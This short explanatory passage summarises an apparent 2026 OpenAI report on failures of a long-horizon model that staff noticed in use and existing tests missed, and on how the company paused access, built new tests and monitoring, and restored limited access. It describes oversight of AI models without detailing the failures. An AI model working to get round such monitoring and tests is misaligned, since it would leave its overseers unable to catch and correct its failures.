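New kinds of failure may have no test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while using a model built for long tasks, and that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It can now use those tests to check later models for the same failures, but people had to notice the first ones.
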